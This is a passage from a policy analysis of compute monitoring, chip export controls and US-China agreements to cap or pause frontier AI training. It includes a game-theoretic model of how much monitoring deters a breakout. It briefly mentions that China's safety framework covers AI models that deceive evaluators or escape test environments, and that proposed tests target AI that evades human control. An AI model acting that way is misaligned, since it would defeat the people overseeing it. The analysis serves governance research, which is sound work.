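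China's cybersecurity regulator has questioned Nvidia about whether location features could give the United States access to secure systems, which Nvidia denies. TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling* reports that the software locates chips using delays in communication with servers that Nvidia runs. China would therefore have to trust a company that answers to the American government, so its suspicion is understandable even if the software is harmless. Under a treaty, China could help design the checks and inspect American chips in return. China's reactions in 2025 and 2026 were to monitoring by one side, so they are weaker evidence of how it would react to monitoring by both.

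Nvidia changed its position in November 2026. According to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking*, it will require some cloud providers outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence tool, and will visit customers' sites to check that chips have stayed there. The tool covers more than 100,000 chips, about 0.5% of the 20.2 million in Epoch AI's count. Political pressure had grown after reports about chief executive Jensen Huang's relationship with an executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore customer that US authorities are investigating over alleged smuggling. Megaspeed says it complies with export law. Nvidia had introduced the tool the year before, so a technical breakthrough does not explain the change.

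By early December, congressional leaders had approved adding the Chip Security Act to the annual defense bill, which still had to pass. They had also approved a bill that would make it harder for a president to loosen export limits. Chipmakers would thus have to track their chips without regaining a market in exchange. They may comply, but this would support a different argument from Shavit's, that a government can make chipmakers accept monitoring by making refusal worse for them.

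### Cloud providers

Cloud providers face a similar change. In November 2026, the US Commerce Department extended its chip controls to the computing that foreign data centers rent out. A supplier now needs a license if it knows its chips will give companies based in China or certain other countries access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that this limit can apply to one data center or several linked ones. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit equals roughly 760 H100s, far fewer than satellites can reliably detect.

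US rules require suppliers to ask who a data center's customers are and to treat a refusal to answer as a warning sign. Data centers that already serve covered customers above the computing limit have 90 days to get a license, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026). Many of these providers will therefore have to collect customer records that a monitoring agreement would also need, which lowers the added cost of joining one.

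The market-access argument is stronger here than for direct sales to China. The investment bank Jefferies estimated that the new rules could reduce Nvidia's data-center revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion in the next year, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). Licensed sales to China, at the October quarter's rate, would have brought in less than $10 billion a year. A cloud provider in Malaysia or Singapore could offer to prove that its Chinese customers were not training forbidden models, and ask for a license on that basis. But the license requirement depends on where a customer has its headquarters, so even a perfect record of the computing would help only if officials chose to accept it.

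While chips are scarce, a chipmaker that cannot sell to one country can sell to another, so it has little reason to accept monitoring in exchange for access to a market. Nvidia, for example, expects no overall loss of revenue because it has a backlog of orders from other customers. Chipmakers would have more reason to accept monitoring if supply caught up with demand. A foreign cloud provider cannot redirect its business so easily, because it cannot move its data centers and may be unable to get the chips at all. Foreign providers may therefore be more willing to accept monitoring than the chipmakers that supply them.

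Cloud providers could lose customers because of monitoring, however. Ansari points out that logging and classifying workloads means collecting information about what clients do with their computing. A client with sensitive work might move to an unmonitored provider. An agreement that covered every large provider would prevent this, so cloud providers, like AI companies, have an interest in rules that bind their competitors.

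### What companies did in 2026

Employees of AI companies argued for common limits in *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter calling on governments to pace the development of the most advanced AI. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating globally. Anthropic committed to the outside evaluators without waiting for others. The news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman of OpenAI said he agreed about pacing and pledged to match that commitment. According to ETV Bharat, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and said Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety and security concerns.

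The companies' choices fit their incentives. Accepting an on-site evaluator exposes some information but does not stop a training run, so a company can do it while its competitors continue. Coordinated pacing is worth much less if competitors don't take part, and neither Anthropic nor OpenAI promised to slow down alone. Meta's delay shows that a company may hold back a model for its own reasons, but not that companies would do so when the danger fell mainly on others.

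Later that month, Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page document stating that each company "should implement" four layers of controls and audits. Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward* argues that the accord compels nothing and leaves unchanged the companies' commercial incentives to keep testing frontier capabilities. It compares the accord with the binding agreements of CFIUS, the US committee that reviews foreign investments for security risks, where the essay's author led a team. By law, those agreements must be effective, verifiable, monitorable and enforceable.

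This criticism is correct about the accord's text. A company that slowed down to comply could still lose customers to one that ignored the accord, and nobody would have the power to establish which company had complied. The accord may be useful as a first draft, because its auditors could later check compliance with a legally binding rule. Congress has begun to consider requiring some of the necessary reporting. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July 2026, would require developers to send the Commerce Department confidential assessments of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally, and to report serious safety incidents within 72 hours. Companies that already had to do this would give up less by joining an international system.

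### Whether monitoring protects incumbents

The accord's firmest promise is that the companies "will meet regularly to establish standards and best practices". Critics of compute monitoring worry about this kind of arrangement. Ansari warns that central control over computing could let established AI companies capture their regulators and could suppress academic and open-source research. Large companies might then support monitoring because it kept smaller ones out. Their support would make monitoring easier to introduce, but the exclusion of smaller companies would make it harder to defend.

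Costs that do not depend on a company's size would fall hardest on smaller companies. If keeping records and receiving inspectors cost every company a hypothetical $5 million a year, that would be less than 0.2% of the price of a $3 billion cluster but 5% of the price of a $100 million one. Governments could avoid much of the problem by setting a high threshold, which would exempt most universities and start-ups until governments had to lower it because algorithms had improved.

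The effect on competition also depends on the rule. A cap on future runs holds back the leaders and lets others catch up, unless the leaders keep models that already exceed it. Under a cap of 10²⁶ FLOP, for example, xAI could keep selling Grok 4, which was trained with five times as much compute, while no newcomer could train a model that large. The cap would then protect xAI from competition. Governments could restrict the sale of existing models above the cap, though the companies with the most influence would object. The risk with an approval requirement is that companies that advise the regulator can help decide who gets approved.

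Shavit replies that a lack of monitoring concentrates power too. Companies with huge numbers of chips can currently develop advanced models without meaningful public oversight, and inspections would make them more accountable. This is a good argument for inspecting large companies, but inspected companies could still shape the rules. Fist and colleagues reject any regulatory system likely to concentrate power in a small set of companies. Ansari mentions a proposal to require consent from several governments before certain training could proceed, which would make it harder for one country's regulator to favor its own companies. Nobody has yet developed the proposal in detail, and governments that each wanted to protect a national champion could still agree to keep newcomers out.

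## What the leading powers and other states gain or lose

Nobody can order the United States or China to accept inspections, so each would join a monitoring regime only if learning about or limiting its rival's training runs was worth opening its own to inspection. Other governments would also have to decide whether to take part, because some control the supply of chips or host large data centers.

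### What a state could gain

A state could gain warning of a rival's progress, assurance that the rival is keeping to the same limit, a lower risk of catastrophe, money saved on the AI race, and access to chips or models. The rule determines which of these it gets.

| Gain | If states only declare large runs | If states cap or pause training |
|---|---|---|
| Warning of a rival's progress | Yes | Yes |
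| Assurance about a shared limit | No, because there is no limit | Yes |
| Lower risk of catastrophe | Only if someone acts on the warning | Yes, while the limit holds |
| Money saved on racing | Little | Some, mostly for companies |
| Access to chips or models | If suppliers offer it | If suppliers offer it |

Advance warning is the easiest benefit for monitoring to provide. If states had to declare a 90-day training run before starting it, rivals would learn of the new model at least three months before anyone could use it. They could use that time to improve their cyber defenses or ask for an explanation. The notice might also calm a government that had overestimated the other side. But Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman warned that such information could make the race more dangerous, because a government that learned it was slightly behind might take fewer safety precautions to catch up.

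Under a declaration rule, inspectors can confirm only that nobody is training a large model in secret. A state that dislikes what its rival declares still has to race or fall behind. Declarations alone would therefore not give methods for controlling AI time to catch up with its capabilities, whereas a cap or pause would slow both states. The Center for American Progress, a think tank, argues that these methods need that time and that the United States and China could help create it.

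A cap on training runs could save a lot of money, but the savings may not interest governments much. According to Chatham House, a British policy institute, the head of OpenAI has projected that future frontier models could each require $100 billion in capital. A cap could make such runs unnecessary, but most of the money would come from private investors, and governments tend to welcome investment. President Trump might see a cap as a loss, since he has said he is open to "reasonable" AI regulation, but "not if it's going to destroy trillions of dollars of value".

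Governments could keep many of AI's benefits even under a strict limit on training. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), who work at MIRI, propose an agreement led by the United States and China that would restrict large training runs and dangerous research but preserve access to current, safe applications. Wasil and colleagues suggest sharing such applications with states that join. Members could withhold models, chips and warnings from outsiders, but a lower risk of catastrophe would protect every country. A small state could therefore leave the inspections to others and be just as safe.

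### Why the leader and the follower disagree

Advance notice helps the state that is behind and costs the state ahead some of its surprise. Suppose, for illustration, that each declared run is worth 1 to the state that is behind at the time and costs the state ahead 0.6. A state that expects to be behind for a share *q* of future runs then gains, on average,

*q* − 0.6 × (1 − *q*)

per run. This is positive when *q* is above 37.5%. Two states that each expect to be behind half the time both gain 0.2 per run, so both should want reciprocal warning. A leader that expects to be behind only 10% of the time loses 0.44 per run, while the follower gains 0.84. Such a leader has reason to refuse, even though the follower gains more than the leader loses.

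A leader gives up more under a cap, so its decision also depends on how dangerous it thinks a race would be. In Gan's game, mutual restraint is worth 2.5 to each country if they share control equally. If a race were no riskier than restraint, a leader that expected more than two-thirds of control would prefer to race. It would have to expect 78% of control if the race carried a 20% risk of catastrophe, and 93% if the risk were 30%. At 40%, the figure Gan uses, even certain victory would be worth only 2.2, so the leader would do better with restraint.

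A follower that values restraint more than the leader does could make concessions to get it. In the deadlock described earlier, moving from a race to equal restraint would lower the leader's payoff by 0.4 and raise the follower's by 2.2. The follower could therefore accept terms that left the leader with about 61% of control. The leader would then do as well as in a race, and the follower would still get 2.1.

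Dario Amodei's September essay on slowing development resembles such an offer, though it came from the leader's side. It combines slower development with measures to preserve the American lead, such as blocking chip sales to China. Poe Zhao, a technology analyst, told The Indian Express that Beijing was likely to weigh both the safety benefits and the competitive consequences of such a proposal. A follower might refuse it despite gaining from it in theory, because agreeing would mean accepting second place.

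China could also offer the United States concessions outside AI. The Greek outlet InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) reported that, at their September summit, the two governments discussed lower tariffs on $30 billion of goods in each direction and American shortages of rare earths. Concessions on minerals might be enough to get advance notice of training runs, but they are unlikely to secure a pause from a government that thinks AI will decide which country dominates.

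### What Washington says

American officials talk as if leading in AI will bring a lasting prize. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November, "We must stay ahead" (Frudd, 2026, *Bessent*). He called Chinese models dangerous and said that the best defense was for American laboratories to stay at the frontier. Trump said that "whoever wins SI wins", where "SI" stands for "super intelligence", his administration's preferred name for AI.

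Trump has also refused to slow down. In September, he said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). On November 19, he told Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation", according to Hürriyet Daily News' *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’* (2026).

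But the next day he announced that he and Xi Jinping had agreed on "joint guardrails", because the technology might be "too super". WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers little results* (2026) notes that Trump did not say what the guardrails would be or when the two countries would negotiate them. These positions are compatible if the guardrails do not slow development. Trump could accept a rule requiring companies to declare large training runs without contradicting himself, but he could hardly accept a cap or a pause.

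The agreements so far require little of either the United States or China. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* reports that Beijing announced a dialogue on AI as an outcome of the leaders' May summit, but Washington issued no parallel statement. In September, the White House confirmed a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for communicating about AI incidents, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). China's Foreign Ministry gave a similar account. The channel had no start date, and InfoCom found it still unclear which incidents would justify using it and what each side would have to share.

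When the two leaders met in Shenzhen, they agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that AI makes, according to Bessent. Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how this will work. The promise does not limit training, and a rival would find it hard to check. The incident channel is closer to monitoring, but governments would use it only after something has gone wrong, and each chooses what to report. Neither measure is much evidence that Washington or Beijing would admit inspectors.

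### What Beijing says

Chinese officials speak more warmly about common rules. In October, Foreign Minister Wang Yi said the two countries should discuss "globally applicable rules and standards", according to Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026). His ministry wants the United Nations to be the main channel for governing AI, but is willing to keep talking to Washington directly. In Shenzhen, Xi told Trump that they should work together to keep AI under human control, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). China gives up little by making these statements, because a country that is behind in AI can gain from rules that bind the leader. None of the statements offers access to Chinese training runs.

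China has been more guarded about slowing down. When Reuters asked in September about American calls to slow frontier development, a Foreign Ministry spokesman replied that threat narratives and "vicious competition" would only disrupt global governance. Zhao reads this as a response to Amodei's description of China, not as a position on any particular mechanism.

Beijing also connects AI diplomacy with chips. After Washington restricted Chinese companies' access to advanced chips abroad in November, China's Ministry of Commerce threatened countermeasures and said the rules went against understandings between the two leaders. The dispute threatened to overshadow the Shenzhen meeting, according to The Straits Times' *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions*. Washington could therefore offer chips in exchange for inspections, although Beijing has held back purchases of the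 American chips already available to it.

China has recognized many of the dangers that worry American AI companies. Its AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 covers models that improve themselves, deceive their evaluators or break out of test environments, and it recommends that developers check safety during training. But the framework is not binding. China's binding rules on generative AI let regulators inspect the training data and algorithms of companies that offer a service to the public in mainland China.

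Chinese companies thus already have to open some training records to their own government, but the rules leave gaps where a foreign inspector would most want to look. They may not cover a developer that keeps a powerful model for internal use, since that may not count as providing a public service, and Zhao says that releasing a model's weights may not clearly count as one either. Neither the Chinese rules nor US law gives an independent evaluator continuing access during training.

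### Whether an enforceable agreement is possible

Chatham House concludes that enforceable agreements are currently politically untenable for both the United States and China. The United States is home to many of the largest AI companies and can regulate them without a treaty, so it has no incentive to bind them internationally. China cannot accept verification that gives third parties access to confidential model weights and training processes. A lasting system may emerge only after a crisis, when doing nothing is clearly worse for politicians than coordinating.

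The argument about the United States describes current policy well, but it leaves out the main thing a treaty could add, which is a limit on Chinese training runs. American law cannot impose one, and in Gan's simulations a leader that restrains itself alone is still exposed to the follower's program. A government that took this risk seriously would have a reason to negotiate even if it could regulate its own companies perfectly.

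The argument about China depends on the method of verification. Shavit's trusted cluster might satisfy a government that wants to protect its model weights, but nobody has built one that both countries trust. For now, China would have to accept more exposure or agree only to cruder checks, such as counting chips.

Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) are more hopeful in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, a joint paper by Chinese and Western researchers that the Safe AI Forum published in November. They argue that verification could allow more cooperation on cross-border risks, because each country would be more confident that the other was keeping its commitments. Governments would turn broad goals into concrete claims that someone could check using methods based on oversight, proofs or infrastructure. The researchers also consider how the two countries could develop these methods in a way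 that both trust, which is important because each would have reason to suspect equipment that the other had designed alone.

Their case conflicts with Chatham House's less than it appears to. Shih and colleagues acknowledge that some methods are less mature than others, and that finding acceptable arrangements will take more research, testing and contact with governments and industry. That work will not make either government want an agreement, but they would need methods that were ready to use if a crisis changed their minds. Governments that waited for a crisis to begin the work could lose the five years that Harack and colleagues allowed for it.

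Smaller exchanges would be useful in the meantime. Carnegie Endowment (2026) proposes that the two countries share ways of testing models for dangerous abilities, such as discovering new pathogens or evading human control. Zhao considers incident notification, uncontrollable AI agents and misuse by criminals or other non-state groups the most practical starting subjects. Both countries can gain from cooperating on these subjects regardless of which is ahead, so the leader has less reason to hold back than it would with a cap.

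### States that make chips or host data centers

Only a few countries produce the most advanced chips and the equipment to make them. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) lists the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. An agreement would give the smaller producers influence over the two leading powers, since nobody could keep a complete count of new chips without them. In return, the smaller producers would have to open some of their most valuable factories to inspectors, and they might lose sales if the agreement restricted exports.

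US allies do not have to accept whatever Washington negotiates. Belfield, who wants the United States and its allies to develop frontier AI together, points out that the allies could build their own joint project if Washington excluded them. The Netherlands and East Asia could supply chips and equipment, Britain and Canada could supply researchers, and Canada, France and Scandinavia could supply energy. Even if the allies' project failed to catch up, withholding these resources from the United States would slow an American project.

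So far, Washington has asked its partners only to keep rivals out of the AI supply chain. *Beijing Bristles As US, 9 Allies Sign AI Supply Chain Pact* (Tseng, 2026) reports that the supply-chain declaration they signed in November commits them to protecting sensitive technologies from "hostile actors". China replied that countries should not form exclusive groups. A system that rewarded countries with chips would need both Taiwan and the Netherlands, and neither signed the declaration.

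Qatar, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates did sign. Countries that want to host large data centers could secure a supply of chips at little sacrifice by accepting inspections. Many of the secrets in such a data center belong to foreign customers, so the host has less to hide than the United States or China. It could lose customers who wanted privacy, but it would lose far more if it could not get chips at all.

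The bargain works only if the supply is reliable. Five days after the signing, Trump said he would not allow American companies to build data centers outside the United States, WGCU reported. If he carried this out, host countries would lose much of the investment they might have secured by accepting inspections.

Countries with neither chip factories nor large data centers have almost nothing to inspect. They would benefit from a safer AI race while giving up little, so their main concern is access to the technology. According to Chatham House, many developing countries depend on the United States or China for AI and put access to infrastructure, data and computing ahead of regulation. Wealthier countries that worry about being left behind have also lost interest in strict rules.

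*The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) describes China as courting the rest of the world with open-source AI. A country that can download a capable model for free has less reason to accept conditions in exchange for a better one. The United States and its partners would have to offer these countries something more, such as computing capacity or help using AI in public services.

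### Chips in exchange for inspection

Belfield proposes making access to chips the reward for good regulation. An International AI Agency would set standards for frontier training runs, monitor whether countries applied them, and promote research and wider access to AI. Under a separate Secure Chips Agreement, members would not export large quantities of the most advanced chips to any country that failed to meet the agency's standards. Belfield bases the proposal on the arrangement that makes nuclear exports conditional on safeguards.

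To qualify, a country would have to regulate frontier training and track its advanced chips. Companies would notify their government of large training runs and might later need its approval. Auditors would receive reports on how the largest data centers used their chips.

| | Certified member | Outsider |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced chips | Can import them in large quantities | Cannot import them in large quantities |
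| Other countries' training runs | Gets assurance that members follow common standards | Gets no such assurance |
| Research and shared AI | Can take part | Has no guaranteed access |
| Obligations | Must regulate training, track chips and accept monitoring | Has none under the agreement |
| Change of status | Loses access if it stops complying | Gains access once it complies |

Belfield would introduce this system gradually. The supplier countries would first set up a chip registry like Shavit's, which could begin with reports from only six companies: Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. Auditors would then check it, and manufacturers would add security features. Members would refuse to supply outsiders only in the last phase. The restrictions would not affect most of the chip trade, because the most advanced AI chips make up about one in 400,000 of all chips.

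Losing access to advanced chips would hurt because they go out of date quickly. If the compute used to train leading models kept growing fivefold a year, an outsider that could match today's largest training run but could buy no more chips would be limited to a run one-fifth the size of the largest after one year and 4% after two. That could persuade a country that wanted to compete at the frontier to accept monitoring. Losing access would not necessarily stop a country from building something dangerous, since better algorithms would let it do more with the chips it already had.

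The threat is weaker under a cap because members' training runs stop growing. Under Shavit's assumptions, an outsider with 10,000 H100s could complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in about four months, or eight months at half speed. If members had capped their runs at that size, the outsider could match them without importing more chips, and could then exceed the cap. Members would still have more computing power to run their models for customers. Belfield's incentive therefore works best when approval rules let frontier models keep growing, and it is weakest under caps, which would do the most to slow the race.

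The threat of withholding chips helps with one kind of free riding. A country might stay outside the agreement to attract companies that want to avoid regulation, as a tax haven attracts companies that want to avoid tax. Belfield calls such a country a "compute haven" and argues that members would not sell it chips, because the haven would undercut their security and their industries. The threat would work less well against a country that made its own chips. A supplier that kept selling to outsiders would also gain the business that the others had given up.

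Access to chips doesn't give the United States a reason to accept inspections either, because American companies already have the best access. Washington would mainly gain assurance that other countries were following the rules. Belfield thinks an agency made up of American allies is more likely than one that includes China, because China objects to export controls and the United States fears espionage. An agency of allies would exclude the rival whose training runs Washington most wants to know about.

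### Why excluded states might build their own supply

Belfield accepts that exclusion would encourage countries to smuggle chips, develop methods that need less computing power, and build their own supply chains. He replies that export controls already have these effects, that smuggling is fairly small, and that China is years if not decades from making what it needs. His reply, written in 2024, is less reassuring now. Trump said in November that "China makes chips too" and predicted that the Chinese would make their own if the United States did not sell to them.

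The value of building a separate supply depends on how long a country expects to be excluded. A country that could qualify within two years might find regulation cheaper than building a new industry. One that expected permanent exclusion would have a strong reason to build, if it could afford to. China probably can. Chatham House reports that its AI investment was set to reach $98 billion in 2025. Most other excluded countries could not build a complete supply chain, but they could buy from China.

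A member might also want its own supply, in case others later excluded it. Some of the security features Belfield lists would make this worry worse. With one, which is close to the kill switch that Nvidia opposed, a chip would slow down or stop working without regular electronic approval from another party. Belfield also describes multiparty control, under which a frontier run could start only after several parties had approved it. China would have more reason to accept an American veto over its runs if it had a veto over American ones, but Washington would then be giving power over American industry to a rival.

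A second supply chain would weaken both monitoring and the incentive to join. Inspectors would have no record of chips from factories outside the registry, so they could no longer calculate how large a hidden cluster might be. Countries that disliked inspections could buy from the second supplier. The original members would then have to lower their standards or offer something besides chips.

Belfield argues that his plan would be less hostile to China than existing export controls, because it would give China a way to regain access to advanced chips. This would work only if China believed that the United States would sell it those chips once it passed inspection. In November, Trump said he wanted to sell China only older chips and would be content to sell it none. An American promise to lift the restrictions after successful inspections would tempt China more now than it will once Chinese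 factories can make equally good chips.

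## When an agreement holds without an outside enforcer

No court can make the United States or China keep an agreement on training runs, so the agreement has to be self-enforcing. Each government must prefer joining to staying out, and then prefer complying to cheating. Scott Barrett argued in *Environment and Statecraft* (2003) that environmental treaties work when their terms achieve both. Gan, who cites him, derives the conditions that a pause in AI development would have to meet. These include a minimum level of monitoring, below which a government gains by cheating, and a maximum, above which the agreement's burdens outweigh its benefits.

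### The two limits

In Gan's game, the leader proposes a level of monitoring and the follower accepts or refuses. If the follower refuses, both countries race. If it accepts, each country pays for the monitoring in advance and then, without knowing what the other will do, decides whether to pause or secretly advance.

The level of monitoring, *m*, is the average number of times a month that inspectors would discover a continuing breakout. The timing of discovery is random. If discovery matters only within a response window of *w* months, the chance that inspectors find the breakout in time is 1 − e^(−*mw*).

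A country that breaks out gets the race payoff (*R*, 1.0 in Gan's example) if inspectors catch it in time, and the breakout payoff (*T*, 3.2) if they do not. Mutual restraint (*C*) gives it 2.5. Complying is at least as good as cheating when

*C* ≥ e^(−*mw*) × *T* + (1 − e^(−*mw*)) × *R*

Subtracting *R* from both sides and dividing by *T* − *R* gives

e^(−*mw*) ≤ (*C* − *R*) ÷ (*T* − *R*)

and taking logarithms gives the deterrence condition:

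*m* ≥ *ξ* ÷ *w*, where *ξ* = ln[(*T* − *R*) ÷ (*C* − *R*)]

*ξ* measures how tempting a breakout is. In the example, it is ln(2.2 ÷ 1.5), or 0.383. *ξ* excludes the cost of monitoring because a country has already paid it, whether or not it cheats.

The price matters when a country decides whether to join. If each unit of *m* costs a country *η*, membership is worth *C* − *ηm*, and staying out is worth *R*. The participation condition is therefore

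*m* ≤ (*C* − *R*) ÷ *η*

Gan sets *η* at 27, so neither country will pay for more than 1.5 ÷ 27 = 0.0556 discoveries a month, or one every 18 months on average.

Some level of monitoring satisfies both conditions only if *ξ* ÷ *w* is no greater than (*C* − *R*) ÷ *η*. The response window *w* must therefore be at least *ξη* ÷ (*C* − *R*), which Gan calls the critical window. In the example, it is 6.89 months. If a country has less time than that to respond, the monitoring needed to deter its rival would cost more than the agreement is worth.

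### Why a 32% chance of discovery can deter

At the start of the pause, the follower would need 12 months to catch up with the halted leader. To deter it from trying, inspectors would need to discover breakouts at an average rate of 0.0319 a month, or one every 31 months. At that rate, they would catch only 32% of breakouts in time, and the other 68% would succeed.

This is enough because the violator has more to lose than to gain. A successful breakout raises its payoff by 0.7, from 2.5 to 3.2, while a failed one lowers it by 1.5. At a 68% chance of success, its average payoff is 2.5, the same as if it complied. With any more monitoring, it would do worse by cheating.

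The two countries gain enough from the agreement to pay for monitoring that makes cheating unprofitable, but a government might still be unwilling to rely on its rival recognizing this. Reducing the chance that cheating succeeds to 10% would take six times as much monitoring and cost each country about 5.2, more than three times what it gains from the agreement. Even if the two countries spent their whole gain on monitoring, a breakout at the start would succeed 51% of the time.

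Discovery also deters a violation only if the other country would respond. In Gan's game, the response is to restart development, which gives the compliant country a payoff of 1.0, compared with 0.6 if it keeps waiting. Restarting recovers a share of control worth 1.2, after allowing for the risk of catastrophe, while development and the added danger to everything else the country values reduce the payoff by 0.8. If waiting were better, the violator would know that the other country would not restart, and no amount of monitoring would deter the violation.

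Fear of catastrophe can therefore weaken an agreement as well as motivate one. Gan also tries the risks from his simulated scenario, in which a race ends in catastrophe 80% of the time and a three-year mutual pause lowers this to 2.3%. At first, a country that discovered a breakout would rather wait than join the race. Its threat to race becomes credible only after 6.1 months of safety research, and the agreement can hold only from then until month 10.4. In a milder scenario with a 28% risk, the threat is credible immediately, but the countries gain so little from restraint that the agreement lasts only a few days. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to 5.3 months.

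### Why the response window shrinks

During a pause, neither country improves its best model, but both keep adding chips. A secret project that starts in the second year has more computing power than one that starts on the first day, so it closes the same gap faster. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months. Research speed at a given level of capability doubles only once a year.

| Months into the pause | Response window (months) | Discoveries needed per month | Payoff after paying for monitoring |
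|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.0319 | 1.638 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.0374 | 1.491 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.0445 | 1.299 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.0539 | 1.044 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.0667 | 0.699 |

A country that stays out gets a payoff of 1.0, so both countries stop wanting the agreement in month 18.9, when the window falls below 6.89 months. Inspectors could still deter a breakout after that, but neither country would find the agreement worth keeping. An outsider comparing the two countries' models would see no change in the gap between the models.

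The date depends heavily on the terms of the agreement and the cost of checking it.

| Change to the example | Last month in which the agreement is supportable |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| The follower matches the leader's safety research | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
| Restarting takes one month | 14.8 |
| Restarting takes two months | 10.9 |
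| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |

At half the cost, the limit is the length of the pause, because a breakout begun after month 31.8 could not succeed before the planned 36 months end. At double the cost, the countries would need a window of 13.8 months, but they start with only 12.

Matched safety research helps because it makes mutual restraint safer without making a breakout more attractive. The follower agrees to do as much safety research as the leader, and inspectors check this along with the pause. In Gan's simulation, matched research reduces the risk of catastrophe during and after a three-year pause by 32%. Applying the same reduction to the game raises the payoff from restraint from 2.5 to 2.6 and shortens the critical window to 5.44 months. The benefit disappears if the extra checks raise the unit cost of monitoring by more than 27%.

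Gan's example has compute growing fourfold a year, which may be too fast. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimated in 2025 that OpenAI's stock of compute was growing 2.2-fold a year, and predicted that larger projects would take longer. If national stocks grew at the slower rate, the window would close later. Governments could also limit how many chips each side adds during the pause, though this would restrict each side's use of existing AI as well as the training of new models.

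### When the follower is close behind

The follower in the main example relies mostly on knowledge that spreads from the leader, but a follower with as much computing power as the leader can rely on its own research. If it is still six months behind but learns nothing from the leader, it catches up in 4.4 months instead of 12. Deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring, and neither country would pay for that much at the original price. At half the price, the critical window would fall to 3.45 months, so they could start an agreement.

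When two countries have equally capable models, a secret advance immediately puts the violator ahead. The other country still has time to respond if the violator needs a large lead before it can do any harm. Gan measures this lead in months of full-speed progress from the start of the pause. If a decisive lead takes six months, no agreement is possible at the original cost of monitoring. If it takes 12 months, the agreement can be sustained until month 12.4, and if it takes 18, until month 22.8.

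The stakes may also be unequal. If the leader expected a race to give it 55% of control instead of half, the follower would gain less from restraint and be more tempted to break out. The agreement could then be sustained only until month 10.8.

A wide American lead gives the United States time to respond to a breakout but also less reason to agree to a pause. As China catches up, the United States may want an agreement more, but the agreement also becomes harder to enforce. Gan's model does not link the size of the lead to the share of control, so it cannot show at what point the two effects balance.

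### How reliable the dates are

The two conditions follow from the rules of the game, and a reader can check the algebra by hand. The dates are much less reliable. They come from Gan's single-author preprint and depend on illustrative values for the payoffs and the cost of monitoring. He does not claim to have estimated how long a treaty would last.

His definition of a successful breakout is also debatable. Under it, the follower succeeds once it passes the leader's frozen model. But even if the follower broke out on the first day and the leader waited the full three years, the leader would still reach expert-level AI first after restarting. The breakout is decisive only if the follower can use its temporary lead, for example to attack or coerce the leader. Otherwise, the leader has less to fear than the shrinking window suggests.

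The model also leaves out the secrets that inspectors might learn. If this exposure reduced each country's gain from joining by 0.3 (a figure not taken from Gan), from 1.5 to 1.2, the critical window would rise from 6.89 to 8.62 months. The agreement would then be supportable only until month 12, even though monitoring would be no less effective. The model also assumes that inspectors never raise false alarms, which might lead a country to restart over a violation that had not happened.

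Even a perfectly designed agreement might fail because mutual racing remains an equilibrium, an outcome that neither side can improve on by changing only its own choice. A country that expects its rival to cheat does better by cheating too. Monitoring makes mutual restraint possible, but each government must also expect the other to show restraint.

Companies that try to slow down without government help have the same problem. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two profit-maximizing companies and a safety threshold that rises steadily as safety research progresses. In one equilibrium, the leading company advances to a chosen distance above the threshold, then pauses until the threshold or its rival catches up. The threat of a future race can keep the leader from going further. But it is also an equilibrium for both companies to race, even when safety research advances almost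 as fast as AI possibly can.

Gan considers only one decision at a time. If the countries expected to renew the agreement repeatedly, they would have more to lose by cheating, so cooperation could be easier than these numbers suggest.

### Benefits that a cheater would lose

Governments could also make an agreement last longer by adding a benefit, such as access to chips or shared AI services. The calculation below extends Gan's example and is not in his paper. The benefit is worth 0.3 to each country, a fifth of what each already gains from restraint, and only the conditions for receiving it vary.

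| Who receives the benefit | Temptation, *ξ* | Critical window (months) | Last supportable month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0.383 | 6.89 | 18.9 |
| Members and outsiders alike | 0.383 | 6.89 | 18.9 |
| Members, even after inspectors catch them cheating | 0.383 | 5.74 | 24 |
| Members, until inspectors catch them cheating | 0.329 | 4.93 | 28 |
| Only members that comply, whether or not inspectors catch the others | 0.201 | 3.01 | 31.8 |

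A benefit that outsiders also receive gives a country no reason to join. It raises every payoff by 0.3, whether or not the country joins, so it affects neither condition.

If only members receive the benefit, the gain from joining over a race rises from 1.5 to 1.8, so each country will pay for up to 0.0667 discoveries a month. But if a violator keeps the benefit, breakout is as tempting as before, and the critical window is 0.383 ÷ 0.0667, or 5.74 months.

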